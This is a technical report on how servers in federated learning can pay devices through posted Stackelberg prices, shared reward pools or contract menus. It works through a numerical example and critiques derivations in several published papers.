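# Paying devices for federated learning: contract menus and Stackelberg prices

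## The payment problem in federated learning

Federated learning trains a machine learning model on data that stays where it was produced. Google introduced it around 2016, at first for phones. The company sends a model to people's phones, each phone trains it a little on its own data, such as what its owner types, and only the resulting changes to the model go back. Hospitals and banks have since adopted the method. The party that wants the model gets most of the benefit, while device owners supply electricity, time and data, and may want something in return. Most research on what to offer them studies prices, usually called Stackelberg pricing, or menus of contracts.

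The server is the party that wants the model trained and pays for it. Papers also call it the task publisher, the model owner or the cloud. A device is a participant that trains on its own data, also known as a client, worker or data owner. Here "device" means both the machine and whoever controls it, because the owner is the one who cares about a drained battery.

### One training round

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google ran a round of training on Android phones. Phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network check in with the server. The server picks a few hundred from perhaps tens of thousands and sends each one the current model and instructions for the computation. Each phone trains the model on its local examples and returns an update. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to those based on more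 examples, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round. Training a small next-word prediction model for Google's keyboard, with 1.4 million parameters, took 3,000 rounds of two or three minutes each, over five days and 1.5 million users.

Between 6% and 10% of the phones dropped out, for example because a connection failed or the owner picked up the phone. Google's server therefore invited 130% of the number it needed and ignored the stragglers. In many of the academic models, the server instead waits for every device, so the slowest one determines how long training takes. This is a reason to pay devices for speed as well as for participation.

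### What a device spends

The payment literature models energy more carefully than any other cost. In *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks*, Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019) take the time for one training pass to be the number of processor cycles it needs divided by the processor's speed, and the energy to be proportional to those cycles times the speed squared. Doubling a device's speed therefore halves the time but quadruples the energy, and each further increase of the same size adds more energy use than the one before.

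The energy used depends heavily on the model. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) reports measurements for *fine-tuning*, which means further training of an existing model on new data. Training a small add-on to a three-billion-parameter language model on 405 of a user's records used about half a battery charge, and 987 records emptied the battery before training finished. Federated learning would not put the whole job on one phone, as those runs did. The model was also far larger than those production systems have handled. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, put the practical limit at millions of parameters. Still, the measurements suggest that energy use would stop being negligible if phones had to train models of the size now in common use.

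Devices also use bandwidth to send their updates, which ranged from kilobytes to tens of megabytes in Google's system. For some language models, an update can be larger than the text it came from. Taking part also puts privacy at risk, even though the raw data never leaves the device. A dishonest server operator can infer private details from individual updates, as Daly and colleagues acknowledge. Adding random noise reduces this risk, and so does cryptographic aggregation, which reveals only the sum of many updates to the server.

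Such costs are less certain to keep devices away than the payment papers tend to suggest. Kang and colleagues call it optimistic to assume that devices will join whenever a server invites them. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, add that the benefits of joining are delayed, uncertain and shared by everyone, which encourages free riding. A free rider can send back the model it received, perhaps with a little noise to disguise it, and still use the finished model.

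Google's system, however, had about ten million daily active devices in 2019 because it put little burden on their owners. Training ran only while the phone was plugged in and unused, and stopped when either condition changed. Participation was also the default, with a right to opt out, so the figure is weak evidence of what owners would accept if asked. Some participants also want the model more than the money. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) makes this point about organisations in particular. It seems right for a hospital that will use the model and whose records noticeably improve it. It is weaker for one phone among millions, whose owner will get much the same keyboard either way. The case for payment is strongest where the work is burdensome and each participant gains little from its own contribution.

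### Hidden type and hidden effort

A server that decides to pay would like to pay each device just enough. Two different kinds of ignorance stand in its way.

A device's *type* is information that the device has and the server lacks, such as the device's cost per unit of work. In the scheme of Kang and colleagues, the type is the quality of the local data, because better data needs fewer training passes to reach a given accuracy. The server cannot identify a particular device's type, but it has data from earlier observations on what share of devices belongs to each type. Nearly all the menu designs assume that the server has these shares, which is a fairly demanding assumption for a server that has never run a paid task.

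*Effort* is the work a device does after it has agreed to take part. A phone may agree to make five passes over its data and make only one. Economists call this problem hidden action or moral hazard. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the standard model, in which the paying party sees only an outcome that depends partly on effort and partly on chance. The server has trouble telling whether a poor update came from a device that skipped work or from one that did the work on unusual data.

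If the server does not know devices' types, it can let devices reveal them through what they choose. If it cannot see effort, offering a choice at the outset does not help much, and pay has to depend on results or on checks. Much of the literature treats hidden type carefully but assumes that hidden effort is not a problem. Kang and colleagues let the server blacklist a device that misbehaves and withhold its pay, which presupposes that the server can detect misbehaviour. *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes self-reporting, in which a device states how much data or computing power it supplied, as the most straightforward way to measure contributions. *Federated Learning in Mobile Edge Networks* (Lim, Luong and colleagues, 2019) notes the underlying assumption that devices train on their real data and submit true results, and concedes that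 it may not hold. Privacy protection makes effort harder to observe, because a server that can see only the sum of the updates has no direct view of what any one device contributed.

### Two ways to pay

In Stackelberg pricing, the server announces terms and each device decides how much to do. This follows the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and followers choose their best responses. The simplest version is a posted price, one payment per unit of contribution, open to every device. In *Motivating Workers in Federated Learning* (Sarikaya and Ercetin, 2019), the server pays for processor speed. Each device weighs the income against an energy cost that grows with the square of the speed. The server anticipates these responses and sets its prices to shorten training within a budget. Another version is a reward pool, a fixed sum that participants share in proportion to their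 contributions. If the pool is 100, a device that does 30% of the total work gets 30. Each device's pay then depends on what the others do, so the devices also compete with one another.

In contract design, the server offers a menu of packages, each with a fixed contribution and a fixed payment. A device chooses one package or declines them all, and it cannot do more or less work at a per-unit rate. The server designs one package for each type of device and sets the terms so that every type prefers its own. In the menu of Kang and colleagues, the packages for devices with better data require more processor speed and pay more.

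Both schemes are leader-follower games, although the usual labels suggest that only the first is. A server that posts a menu also moves first, and the devices respond with their best choice. Dütting and colleagues describe contract design in these terms. A posted price is also a special kind of menu. A price of 6 per unit offers one unit for 6, two for 12, and every other quantity at the same rate. A server free to write any menu can therefore always reproduce a posted price, but there is generally no price that reproduces a menu of two packages.

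The schemes differ in what the server may offer and what it is assumed to know. Sarikaya and Ercetin give each device its own price, calculated from that device's cost, so their server must know the costs. Kang and colleagues assume the server knows only how common each type is. If a paper reports that one scheme earns more than the other, part of the difference may come from these assumptions.

### Whether anyone pays this way

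As of early December 2026, there is no well-documented case of a production federated learning system that pays devices through contract menus or Stackelberg prices. Google, Apple and Meta have all run federated learning on consumer devices, and the published descriptions mostly cover eligibility rules, privacy and the owner's right to decline.

Google's newest system is even further from the situation the payment models describe. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that phones now encrypt and upload their training data, and that secure hardware on the server does most of the computing. Google already uses this system for its keyboard. Owners can still opt out, but there is no longer much processor energy to compensate them for. A server that paid owners would mainly be buying permission to use their data.

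The closest things to paid training are on blockchains. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters on the Bittensor network, where anyone could join. Their system, Gauntlet, estimated how much each contribution improved the model and paid participants on that basis in tokens of real value. In *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), each machine earns tokens in proportion to the work it does, much as a reward pool is divided. But these projects pay more for computing power than for access to private data. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), a later and larger run with Gauntlet, the system assigns participants the data they train on, so it is not strictly federated learning.

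FLock, a blockchain platform that offers federated learning, requires participants to put down a deposit. According to FLock's *Introducing FL Alliance*, participants who propose an update earn a reward that depends on their deposit if the others vote for it, and can lose the deposit if the others vote against it. FLock does not offer a menu of contracts for different types of participant, and it bases the reward on the deposit and the vote instead of a price per unit of work. The results on prices and menus therefore rest on theory and simulation, with no record of how real devices respond to either kind of offer.

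### A running example

A small example shows what the server earns under each scheme. Each unit of contribution, q, is worth 12 to the server. Supplying q costs a device cq²/2, where c is the device's type. Half the devices have c = 1 and half have c = 2. Each device knows its own c, but the server knows only these proportions. For now, the server can verify q, so a device's type is hidden but its effort is not.

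The squared term makes each additional unit cost more than the last, much as energy use rises with processor speed. The flat value of 12 is a simplification that lets us treat each device separately. Bonawitz and colleagues found diminishing gains beyond a few hundred devices per round, so in practice one device's work is worth less when many others have joined.

Suppose the server intends a contribution q₁ and a payment t₁ for devices with c = 1, and q₂ and t₂ for devices with c = 2. The *participation constraint*, also called individual rationality, requires that no device lose by taking part. If staying out is worth zero, payment must at least cover cost:

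t₁ − q₁²/2 ≥ 0

t₂ − q₂² ≥ 0

(With c = 2, the cost cq²/2 is simply q².) *Incentive compatibility* requires that each type do best by choosing the package meant for it:

t₁ − q₁²/2 ≥ t₂ − q₂²/2

t₂ − q₂² ≥ t₁ − q₁²

Both sides of each line describe the same device. A low-cost device that takes the other package gets that package's payment and does that package's amount of work, but still at its own low cost. Tu and colleagues define the condition to mean that no participant can gain by misreporting its resources or costs. The two definitions are equivalent if the server assigns packages according to what devices report.

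If the server knows every device's type, it can make each device a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Incentive compatibility is then no longer a constraint, because no device has a second package to choose. The server pays each device exactly its cost, t = cq²/2, and keeps 12q − cq²/2. One more unit of q is worth 12 to the server and adds about cq to the cost, so the server should ask for more until cq = 12, which gives q = 12/c.

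| Type | Contribution | Value to server | Cost and payment | Server keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 12 | 144 | 72 | 72 |
| c = 2 | 6 | 72 | 36 | 36 |

With the types equally common, the server earns 54 per device on average. This is the *full-information benchmark*. No scheme that respects the participation constraint can beat it, since these contributions maximize value minus cost and the server keeps all of the difference. Each device's payment just covers its cost, so it is indifferent between joining and staying away. The usual convention is that it joins, because a trivially higher payment would make it prefer to.

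The benchmark fails when device types are hidden. Suppose the server offers both packages and lets each device choose. A device with c = 1 makes nothing from its own package, but the other package pays it 36 for work that costs it only 18. It will therefore take the other package, which violates the first of the two incentive constraints. A device with c = 2 will keep its own package, because supplying 12 units would cost it 144 against a payment of 72. So every device supplies 6 units for 36, and the server earns 36 per device instead of 54.

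## How to set a Stackelberg price

A posted price has no packages, so a low-cost device cannot gain by taking an offer meant for another device. The server has to set the rate per unit high enough that devices do a useful amount of work, but low enough that it doesn't pay out most of what the work is worth.

The standard method is *backward induction*, which means solving a game from its last move to its first. The devices move last, so the server first works out what each device would do at any given price, then picks the price that gives the server the best result.

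### The procedure, with the running example

The server first decides what to pay for, which must be something the device controls and the server can measure. Published schemes pay for processor speed, quantity of data, how often a device takes part, or how little privacy noise it adds. In *Degree of Staleness-Aware Data Updating in Federated Learning* (2025), the server pays devices to replace old data with new. In the running example, the server pays for units of contribution, q, at a price p.

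The next step is to write down the device's payoff, which is its income minus its cost:

pq − cq²/2

The device keeps adding work until the cost of one more unit equals the price p. Setting the derivative of its profit, p − cq, to zero gives its best response, q = p/c. At any price, a device with c = 1 does twice as much work as one with c = 2.

The server then substitutes this response into its own payoff. It keeps 12 − p on each unit. With the two types equally common, the average contribution is half of p plus half of p/2, or 0.75p. The server therefore earns, per device,

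0.75p(12 − p)

The server's average profit is largest at p = 6, where it earns 27. The low-cost device supplies 6 units and the high-cost device supplies 3. A price of 3 would give the server a wider margin on half as much work, and a price of 9 would buy more work at a thinner margin. At either price, the server would earn 20.25 on average. At a price of 6, a low-cost device receives 36 for work that costs it 18, and a high-cost device receives 18 for work that costs it 9, so devices keep 13.5 on average.

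Many published models have no simple formula at this stage, so the server has to search. In *CoSIFL* (2025), the server chooses both a reward and a number of training rounds. It finds the best reward for each possible number of rounds, then keeps the cheapest combination.

The last step is to check that the solution exists and is unique. The device's payoff curves downward everywhere (its second derivative is −c), so the device has one best response to each price. The server's payoff also curves downward, so it has one peak. The result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the devices respond as well as they can and no other price would earn the server more, given how the devices would respond to it. The check matters more when devices affect one another's pay, because several patterns of response may then be possible at the same price, and the server could not predict which would occur.

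### What knowing the costs would add

The 27 is half the full-information benchmark of 54. Hidden costs do not explain the gap, because a server that knew every device's cost would still choose a price of 6. At a price p, the server earns (12 − p)p/c from a device with cost c. The cost only scales this amount, so the best price is the same for every device.

The server earns 27 less than it could because it pays the same rate on every unit. A device's first units cost it almost nothing but still earn it 6 each, so the devices keep 13.5 of that 27. Nobody gets the other 13.5, because each device contributes only half the amount that would maximize value minus cost.

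This result depends on the shape of the cost curve. With a cost of cq³/3, the best price would be 4 for both types. With a cost of cq + q²/2, where even the first unit is expensive, the best prices would be 6.5 for low-cost devices and 7 for high-cost devices. If the server could not tell them apart, it would pay every device 6.75 and lose only about 0.06 per device.

To compute a posted price, the server must know what a unit is worth to it and how strongly contributions respond to the price. In the running example, it needs to know how common each type is only to forecast its bill. A server that knows none of this can still learn a price by trial and error, as described under "Which scheme fits which conditions".

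### A shared reward pool

With a posted price, the server's bill depends on how many devices take part and how much work they do, whereas a reward pool fixes the bill in advance. *A Reward Response Game in the Blockchain-powered Federated Learning System* (Jiang and Wu, 2021) analyses a pool that devices share according to how much data each has processed. In this model, c is a constant cost per unit of work, with no squared term.

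Suppose n devices share a pool R, and their contributions add up to Q. A device that contributes q earns

Rq/Q − cq

Working more raises its share but also raises Q, which makes each unit worth less. Setting the derivative to zero gives

R(Q − q)/Q² = c

Adding up this condition over all n devices gives R(n − 1)/Q = nc, and so

Q = R(n − 1)/(nc)

Each device supplies an equal part of that total. With R = 100 and c = 1:

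| Devices | Total contribution | Contribution per device | Pay per device | Each device keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

Going from two devices to ten nearly doubles the total work at no extra cost to the server, although each device does about a third as much. But each of the ten keeps only 1, so even a small fixed cost of taking part would drive some of them away. A pool works only if devices compete for it. With a single device, the formula gives a contribution of zero, because that device can claim the whole pool with a token effort.

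Jiang and Wu's simulations also show where a larger pool stops helping. With five identical devices and a pool of 200, each device trained for 32 units of time, as the formula predicts. A pool of 400 doubled that to 64. But devices had to upload their results before a deadline, which in one case left at most 90 units for training. They reached that limit with a pool of 600, so raising the pool to 1,000 did not increase training time.

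How the server divides the pool also affects how long devices train. In a five-device example with a pool of 1,000, devices trained for a total of 662 units of time when the server divided the pool by data processed, and 543 when it divided the pool by the accuracy of each device's model. Accuracy improves more slowly the longer a device trains, so the accuracy rule paid less for later work.

If costs differ, the sum of the devices' costs replaces nc in the formula. The server then needs to know how many devices will take part and their average cost, but not which device has which cost. However, devices with high costs may stay out. Suppose five devices have a unit cost of 1, five have a unit cost of 2, and the pool is 100. The low-cost devices supply 80 units, so a unit earns about 1.25. That is less than the other devices' unit cost, so they contribute nothing. The server has to know enough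 about the spread of costs to predict which devices will stay out.

To choose R, it also has to know how fast extra work loses value. If every unit were worth the same, total work would rise in proportion to the pool, and the best pool would be either zero or as large as possible. Jiang and Wu instead value the total at θ log(1 + εQ), where θ and ε are constants that describe how much accuracy is worth and how quickly data improves it. With equal costs and no deadline, the best pool is then

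R = θ − nc/(ε(n − 1))

provided that this is positive.

Their proof that the devices' equilibrium is unique is flawed because it relies on a condition that cannot hold for every device at once when there are two or more. The conclusion is still right and can be shown with a shorter argument. At equilibrium, each device's share of the work is 1 − cQ/R, or zero if that is negative. These shares shrink as Q grows, so they add up to 1 at only one value of Q.

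A pool is also harder for the devices, because each has to anticipate what the others will contribute. Jiang and Wu let the devices adjust repeatedly until none would gain by changing. In *FEDBUD*, Liu and Wang (2026) give each device an estimate of the others' combined contribution. Their server offers a new pool every round, and a device's share depends on how much data it uses and how little privacy noise it adds. For a given estimate, the server has to quadruple the pool to double the data a device uses. To calculate the pool, the server needs every device's computing cost and privacy cost, not just an average. Liu and Wang prove that a consistent estimate exists, but not that there is only one.

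Jiang and Wu also assume that no device joins or leaves. This assumption matters a good deal because the total depends directly on n. Prices that change as devices arrive are covered later in this report.

### A separate price for each device

In the running example, the server gains nothing by setting a separate price for each device, because every unit of work is worth 12 regardless of which device supplies it. It matters which devices do the work in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2023), because devices hold different kinds of data and a model trained mostly on the cheapest devices would fit the other devices' data badly.

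Each device chooses q, the probability that it takes part in a round, and the server offers it a personal price P per unit of q. For example, a device that is offered a price of 10 and chooses a q of 0.3 receives 3. The server sets the prices to minimize the expected error after a set number of rounds, within a fixed budget.

To keep the model from leaning towards frequent participants, the server divides each update by the device's probability of taking part. An update from a device that joins one round in ten counts ten times as much as it otherwise would. On average the result is the same as if everyone had joined, but it is noisier. Luo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the remaining error. The part that depends on participation is proportional to the sum, over all devices, of

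(1 − q)a²G²/q

where a is the device's share of all the data and G is a limit on the size of its training steps. The term is zero for a device that always takes part, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. The server therefore cannot afford to lose any device completely.

Taking part with probability q costs a device cq². Its payoff also includes an *intrinsic value*, the benefit it gets from a better model. Without that value, the device's best response to a price P is q = P/(2c), much as in the running example. The server then chooses prices that minimize the error bound within its budget. For devices that have no intrinsic value and take part sometimes but not always, the solution makes q proportional to the cube root of a²G²/c, and P proportional to the cube root of a²G²c². A device with twice the cost c of another with similar data gets a price 59% higher and still takes part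 about 21% less often. The server pays it more because it takes part less often, and raising a low probability further reduces the error a lot.

The server offers a lower price to devices that place a higher intrinsic value on the model. Above a certain intrinsic value, the price is negative and the device pays to take part. Among 40 devices, none had a negative price when intrinsic value was zero, three did when it averaged 4,000, and five did when it averaged 80,000. Because of the lower price, a device that values the model more takes part less, other things equal.

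Each device has a single best response to its price. Choosing the prices is harder for the server, because its budget constraint could create several local optima. Luo and colleagues find an approximate solution by fixing the devices' total cost, solving the simpler problem that remains, and searching over possible totals.

An experiment with 40 Raspberry Pis, which are small, cheap computers, and a laptop as the server compared the Stackelberg prices with a uniform price and with prices proportional to each device's quantity of data. All three had the same budget. The times below are how long training took to reach a target accuracy.

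| Training data | Individual prices | Prices by data quantity | Uniform price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 668 s | 759 s | 871 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 411 s | 1,096 s | 1,767 s |
| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 1,412 s | 1,766 s | 2,645 s |

Individual prices saved between 23% and 77% of the time needed under a uniform price. Luo and colleagues give a headline saving of 69% for the digits, but their table implies 77%. The computers really did the training, but their costs and intrinsic values were random numbers and they took part as the formula prescribes, so the test provides little evidence of how owners would react to such prices.

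The server in this scheme must know every device's cost, intrinsic value, share of the data and typical step size. It can estimate the step size from what devices send back during training. The cost and the intrinsic value are private, and a device that expected a higher price for a higher cost would have a reason to exaggerate its cost. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they assume complete information and leave the more realistic case of incomplete information for later work. Some of the scheme's measured advantage over a uniform price therefore comes from assuming that the server has this information.

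### When the devices name the price

In most of the Stackelberg schemes that Tu and colleagues catalogue, the buyer of training moves first. In *Joint Service Pricing and Cooperative Relay Communication for Federated Learning*, Feng, Niyato and colleagues (2018) reverse the order, arguing that sellers usually set prices before buyers decide. Each device announces a price per unit of its data, and the server then decides how much to buy from each.

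Backward induction now starts with the server. Feng and colleagues assume that s units of a device's data are worth a − b·exp(−ks) to it, where a, b and k are constants, so each unit adds less than the last. The server buys until the next unit is worth only the price p:

s = (1/k) ln(kb/p)

The device anticipates this and sets the price that maximizes its profit. If processing the data costs the device almost nothing, and we ignore the cost of sending the update, the best price is kb/e, about 37% of what the first unit is worth to the server. At that price, the server pays the device about 58% of the value it gets from the data.

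The devices gain a lot from moving first here, partly because of the convenient assumption that each device's data has a separate value, so no device can undercut another by selling a substitute. Among thousands of phones with similar data, competition would presumably push prices well below this level.

In the full model, a device out of the server's range can pass its update through another device, so devices choose routes and transmission power as well as prices. Feng and colleagues prove that the server's response to any set of prices is unique, but they find the devices' choices numerically and don't prove that these are unique. In their example with nine devices, the device with the highest price also relayed a neighbour's update, and they attribute its price to the relaying. This explanation is doubtful, because the value parameters they gave that device would alone make its price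 the highest.

In this scheme, the server sees the prices and needs to know only what the data is worth to it. Each device must now know how much its data would improve the server's model. That might be a reasonable requirement for a hospital negotiating over a rare set of records, but the owner of a phone has no way of knowing this.

### Paying for speed or accuracy

Sarikaya and Ercetin return to a server that moves first, and apply the method to processor speed under a budget B. Suppose a task needs m processor cycles and a device runs at speed s. It earns ps and spends κms² on energy, where κ depends on the chip. Its best response is s = p/(2κm), up to its maximum speed. If K identical devices take part and the server spends its whole budget, the price is

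p = √(2κmB/K)

For devices that differ, there is no such formula, and the server has to solve for the prices numerically from each device's energy cost.

The server waits for the slowest device, so adding devices lengthens each round. Sarikaya and Ercetin treat each device's finishing time as random. For K identical devices, the expected wait for the slowest is m/s multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. If the same budget covers ten devices instead of two, each runs at about 45% of its former speed, and a round takes about 4.4 times as long.

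More devices also bring more varied data, so training needs fewer rounds. In simulations with handwritten digits, total training time first fell as devices joined, then rose. The best number of devices was higher when the budget was larger or the error target stricter. So the server has to decide both how many devices to pay and how much to pay them, and the price formula gives only the amount. A server that ignored stragglers, as Google's does, would have less reason to limit the number of devices.

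In *Federated Learning for Edge Networks* (Khan, Pandey and colleagues, 2019), the server pays devices for local accuracy, meaning how much each device improves its own copy of the model before sending an update. The server offers a reward per training pass, and each device chooses how many passes to make. More work on the device means fewer rounds of communication.

The server can start without knowing the devices' costs. It announces a rate, the devices reply with their best responses, and it adjusts the rate until the process settles. This works if devices reply honestly, but a device might understate its willingness to work if it takes into account how its reply will affect the next rate.

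Khan and colleagues simulated five devices with equal amounts of data. Higher payment rates led devices to do more local training. Slow connections did too, since extra local passes reduced the need for communication. They did not compare their prices with any other payment scheme, so the results show that the simulated devices follow the model, but not that the prices are good.

### Recent schemes

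Newer schemes mostly keep this method and give each side more choices, though some drop the payment. In *Incentive-Compatible Federated Learning with Stackelberg Game Modeling* (Javaherian, Turney and colleagues, 2025), the server sets a factor that scales each device's influence on the model, and devices choose how many training passes to make. Their response has the same form as p/c, with the factor in place of the price. Javaherian and colleagues report that accuracy varied 99% less across devices than under standard averaging. But the server doesn't pay the devices, so it is unclear why an owner who cares only about battery life would respond this way.

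*Incentive mechanism design for semi-asynchronous blockchain-based federated edge learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that pays devices for training. The devices are small local servers that can either train the model or earn rewards by maintaining a blockchain. The server that pays them for training posts a price per unit of data, adjusted for quality, and each device then divides a limited budget between the two activities. The algorithm alternates between the devices' choices and the server's price until the server's payoff stops changing, which took about 80 iterations.

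In a simulation, ten devices trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, for 50 rounds. Average accuracy was about 7% higher than when devices chose their activities at random, and about 3% higher than under simple rules that assigned the devices with the most data to training or those with the most computing power to the blockchain. The comparison didn't include another way to set prices, so the gains may come from dividing the work better.

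The derivation of the price also goes wrong at the substitution step, where Liu and colleagues calculate how the server's payoff changes with the price while holding the devices' contributions fixed. A lower price then always looks better for the server, so they conclude that it should pay the least that devices will accept. To find that minimum, the server would have to know every device's energy, communication and data costs.

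In the running example, the devices supply 6 and 3 units at a price of 6. A server that mistakenly took those amounts as fixed would cut the price to 3, where both types would just break even on the same work. But the devices would respond by halving their contributions, and the server would earn 20.25 instead of 27. If it then repeated the calculation with the new contributions, it would cut the price to 1.5 and earn even less.

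## How to design a menu of contracts

Under a posted price, the server pays a device the same rate for every unit of work, even though some units cost the device less than others. If it offers a menu instead, the server sets one total payment for each package, so it can pay much closer to what the work costs, provided it keeps low-cost devices from taking the package meant for high-cost ones.

### Types and their shares

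The server first chooses a private fact about devices that affects the cost of their work, such as the quality of their data. It divides devices into types by this fact and ranks the types from best to worst. The standard method requires each extra unit of contribution to cost better types less than worse ones. In the running example, devices with c = 1 rank above devices with c = 2 because each unit costs them half as much.

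Finer distinctions between types let the server earn more. In the running example, a single package earns at most 36 per device. Two packages reach that maximum: 6 units for 36, and 12 units for 72, which only low-cost devices would accept. The best menu of two packages earns 48. Kang and colleagues found that the server's simulated profit rose with the number of types. But the server has to estimate another cost and another share for each type it adds.

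The server can estimate each type's share of the devices from earlier tasks or a survey. In the running example, each share is one half.

### Reducing the constraints

The next step is to write down the participation and incentive constraints for every type. The running example has four constraints. Ten types would have 100. Ten would be participation constraints, and the other ninety would be incentive constraints, because each type could choose any of nine other packages. Most of these constraints follow from the others. The proofs are in *Towards Secure Blockchain-enabled Internet of Vehicles* (2018), an earlier paper by Kang and others about paying roadside computers to check blockchain records. The running example makes their logic easy to follow.

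Only the highest-cost type's participation constraint matters. If the package meant for that type covers its costs, a lower-cost device could take the same package and make a profit, because it can do the work for less. Incentive compatibility guarantees that the package meant for the lower-cost device is at least as good for it.

The incentive constraints also restrict how much work each package can require. Adding the two constraints in the running example cancels both payments and leaves

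q₁² ≥ q₂²

So the low-cost device must do at least as much work as the high-cost device, whatever the server pays.

This ranking makes most of the incentive constraints unnecessary. Suppose a third type has c = 3 and a still smaller package. If a device with c = 2 has no reason to switch to that package, the extra pay in its own package must cover its extra work. The same extra pay more than covers the extra work for a device with c = 1, so that device prefers the middle package to the smallest one. If it also prefers its own package to the middle one, it prefers its own to the smallest as well. The server therefore only has to stop each type from taking the next smaller package.

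Once the server has set payments as low as it can, no device gains by choosing a larger package than the one meant for its type. The extra pay in each larger package just covers the extra cost for the type it is meant for, so it doesn't cover the higher extra cost for a worse type. With ten types, the server is left with one participation constraint, nine incentive constraints between neighbouring packages, and the requirement that better types do at least as much work.

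### Solving for payments and contributions

The server lowers payments until the remaining constraints hold with equality. It starts with the worst type, whose payment just covers its cost:

t₂ = q₂²

A low-cost device could take this package and keep q₂²/2, since the work would cost it only half the payment. Its own package must leave it the same amount:

t₁ = q₁²/2 + q₂²/2

The first term is the low-cost device's cost. The second is its *information rent*, the surplus the server must leave it so that it doesn't pose as a high-cost device. The rent depends on the size of the high-cost device's package, because the low-cost device could take that package instead.

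With the payments settled, the server can choose the contributions. Its average profit per device is

½(12q₁ − q₁²/2 − q₂²/2) + ½(12q₂ − q₂²)

Setting the derivative with respect to q₁ to zero gives 12 − q₁ = 0, so q₁ = 12. For q₂, the condition is 12 − 3q₂ = 0, so q₂ = 4. The low-cost device does more work, as the ranking requires, so this is the best menu:

| Type | Contribution | Payment | Cost to device | Device keeps | Server keeps |
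|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 12 | 80 | 72 | 8 | 64 |
| c = 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 32 |

The server earns 48 on average. A low-cost device would keep 8 from either package, and by convention we assume it takes the one meant for it. A high-cost device that took the larger package would lose 64.

If the server kept the high-cost package at its full-information size of 6 units, a low-cost device could take it and make a profit of 18. The server would then have to pay 90 instead of 80 for the larger package, and would earn 45 on average. By cutting the smaller package to 4 units, the server loses 4 on each high-cost device but saves 10 on each low-cost device.

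The server stops shrinking the smaller package at 4 units because a further cut would lose as much as it saved. At that point, a high-cost device's work is worth 12 at the margin and costs the device 8, so a small cut would lose the server 4 per unit. It would also reduce the low-cost device's rent by 4 per unit. The larger package stays at the efficient 12 units because no type has lower costs than the device it is meant for, so shrinking it would save no rent.

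The server still falls 6 short of the benchmark of 54. Devices keep 4 of this 6 as rent, and the other 2 is lost because high-cost devices do less work than is efficient.

### Errors in the estimates

The server should shrink the smaller package further when a larger share of devices has low costs, because doing so saves rent on more devices and loses work from fewer. If 80% of devices had low costs, the best menu would be 12 units for 74 and 2 units for 4.

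If the server's operator wrongly assumed that the types were equally common, the server would offer the original menu and earn 57.6 per device instead of 60. Devices would still choose the packages meant for them, because the constraints don't depend on how common each type is.

Errors in the estimated costs can do more harm. The low-cost device is indifferent between the packages, so if its true c were 1.1 instead of 1, it would take the smaller one, which would leave it with 7.2 instead of 0.8. To prevent this, the server would have to pay 86.4 for the larger package. If the worst type's true c were 2.1, its 4 units would cost it 16.8, more than its payment, and it would not join. A cautious server would therefore pay somewhat more than the formulas require.

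The ranking can also be wrong if devices have other costs. Suppose that joining costs each low-cost device an extra 10, perhaps because its owner cares more about privacy. It would then lose 2 on either package and stay out, even though its work costs less. Checking only the high-cost device's participation constraint would therefore not be enough.

### Data quality and processor speed

Kang and colleagues apply the method to processor speed, f, with data quality, θ, as the type. A device makes ψ/θ passes over its data in each round, where ψ is a constant, and one pass uses energy E = κf², where κ depends on the chip and on the amount of data. With the energy needed to send the update, a round costs the device

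(ψ/θ)κf² + E_com

This cost has the same form as cq²/2 in the running example, apart from the fixed sending cost. Better data lowers the cost of running at any given speed. Faster processing benefits the server by leaving more time before a deadline, and the benefit grows with the logarithm of that time.

Kang and colleagues number the types upwards from the worst data, so type 1 is the one whose participation constraint matters. Solving the constraints from there gives the payment for type n:

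R_n = E_com + (ψ/θ₁)E₁ + Σ (ψ/θ_i)(E_i − E_{i−1}), summed from i = 2 to n

The first two terms cover the costs of type 1. Each step up the menu then adds what the extra energy costs the type that takes that package. Likewise, in the running example, the smaller package pays 16, and going from 4 units to 12 costs a low-cost device 64 more, so the larger package pays 80.

Kang and colleagues then substitute the payments into the server's profit and find the best speeds numerically. In their menu, devices with better data run faster. If the server knew every type, it would have devices with worse data run slightly faster than the others. Those devices make more passes, so extra speed uses more energy but also saves more time, and the two effects nearly cancel. The menu reverses the order only because slowing these devices reduces the rents of devices with better data. The final check on the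 ranking therefore matters more here than in the running example, where better types do more work even with full information.

One line of the derivation is misleading because it makes the participation constraint hold with equality for every type, which would leave no device any rent. The same simplified problem also requires each type to be indifferent between its own package and the next one down. Both conditions can hold only if every type except the best does no work. In the running example, the server would then have only one package, 12 units for 72, and would earn 36 instead of 48.

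This is almost certainly a mistake, because it conflicts with the payment formula above and with a lemma that only type 1's participation constraint is needed. *Towards Secure Blockchain-enabled Internet of Vehicles* has a nearly identical derivation and applies the equality only to type 1. The line is still in the version that Kang and colleagues posted with corrections to the published paper. Anyone who uses that version should impose the equality on type 1 alone and restore the factor ψ missing from one term of the total payment.

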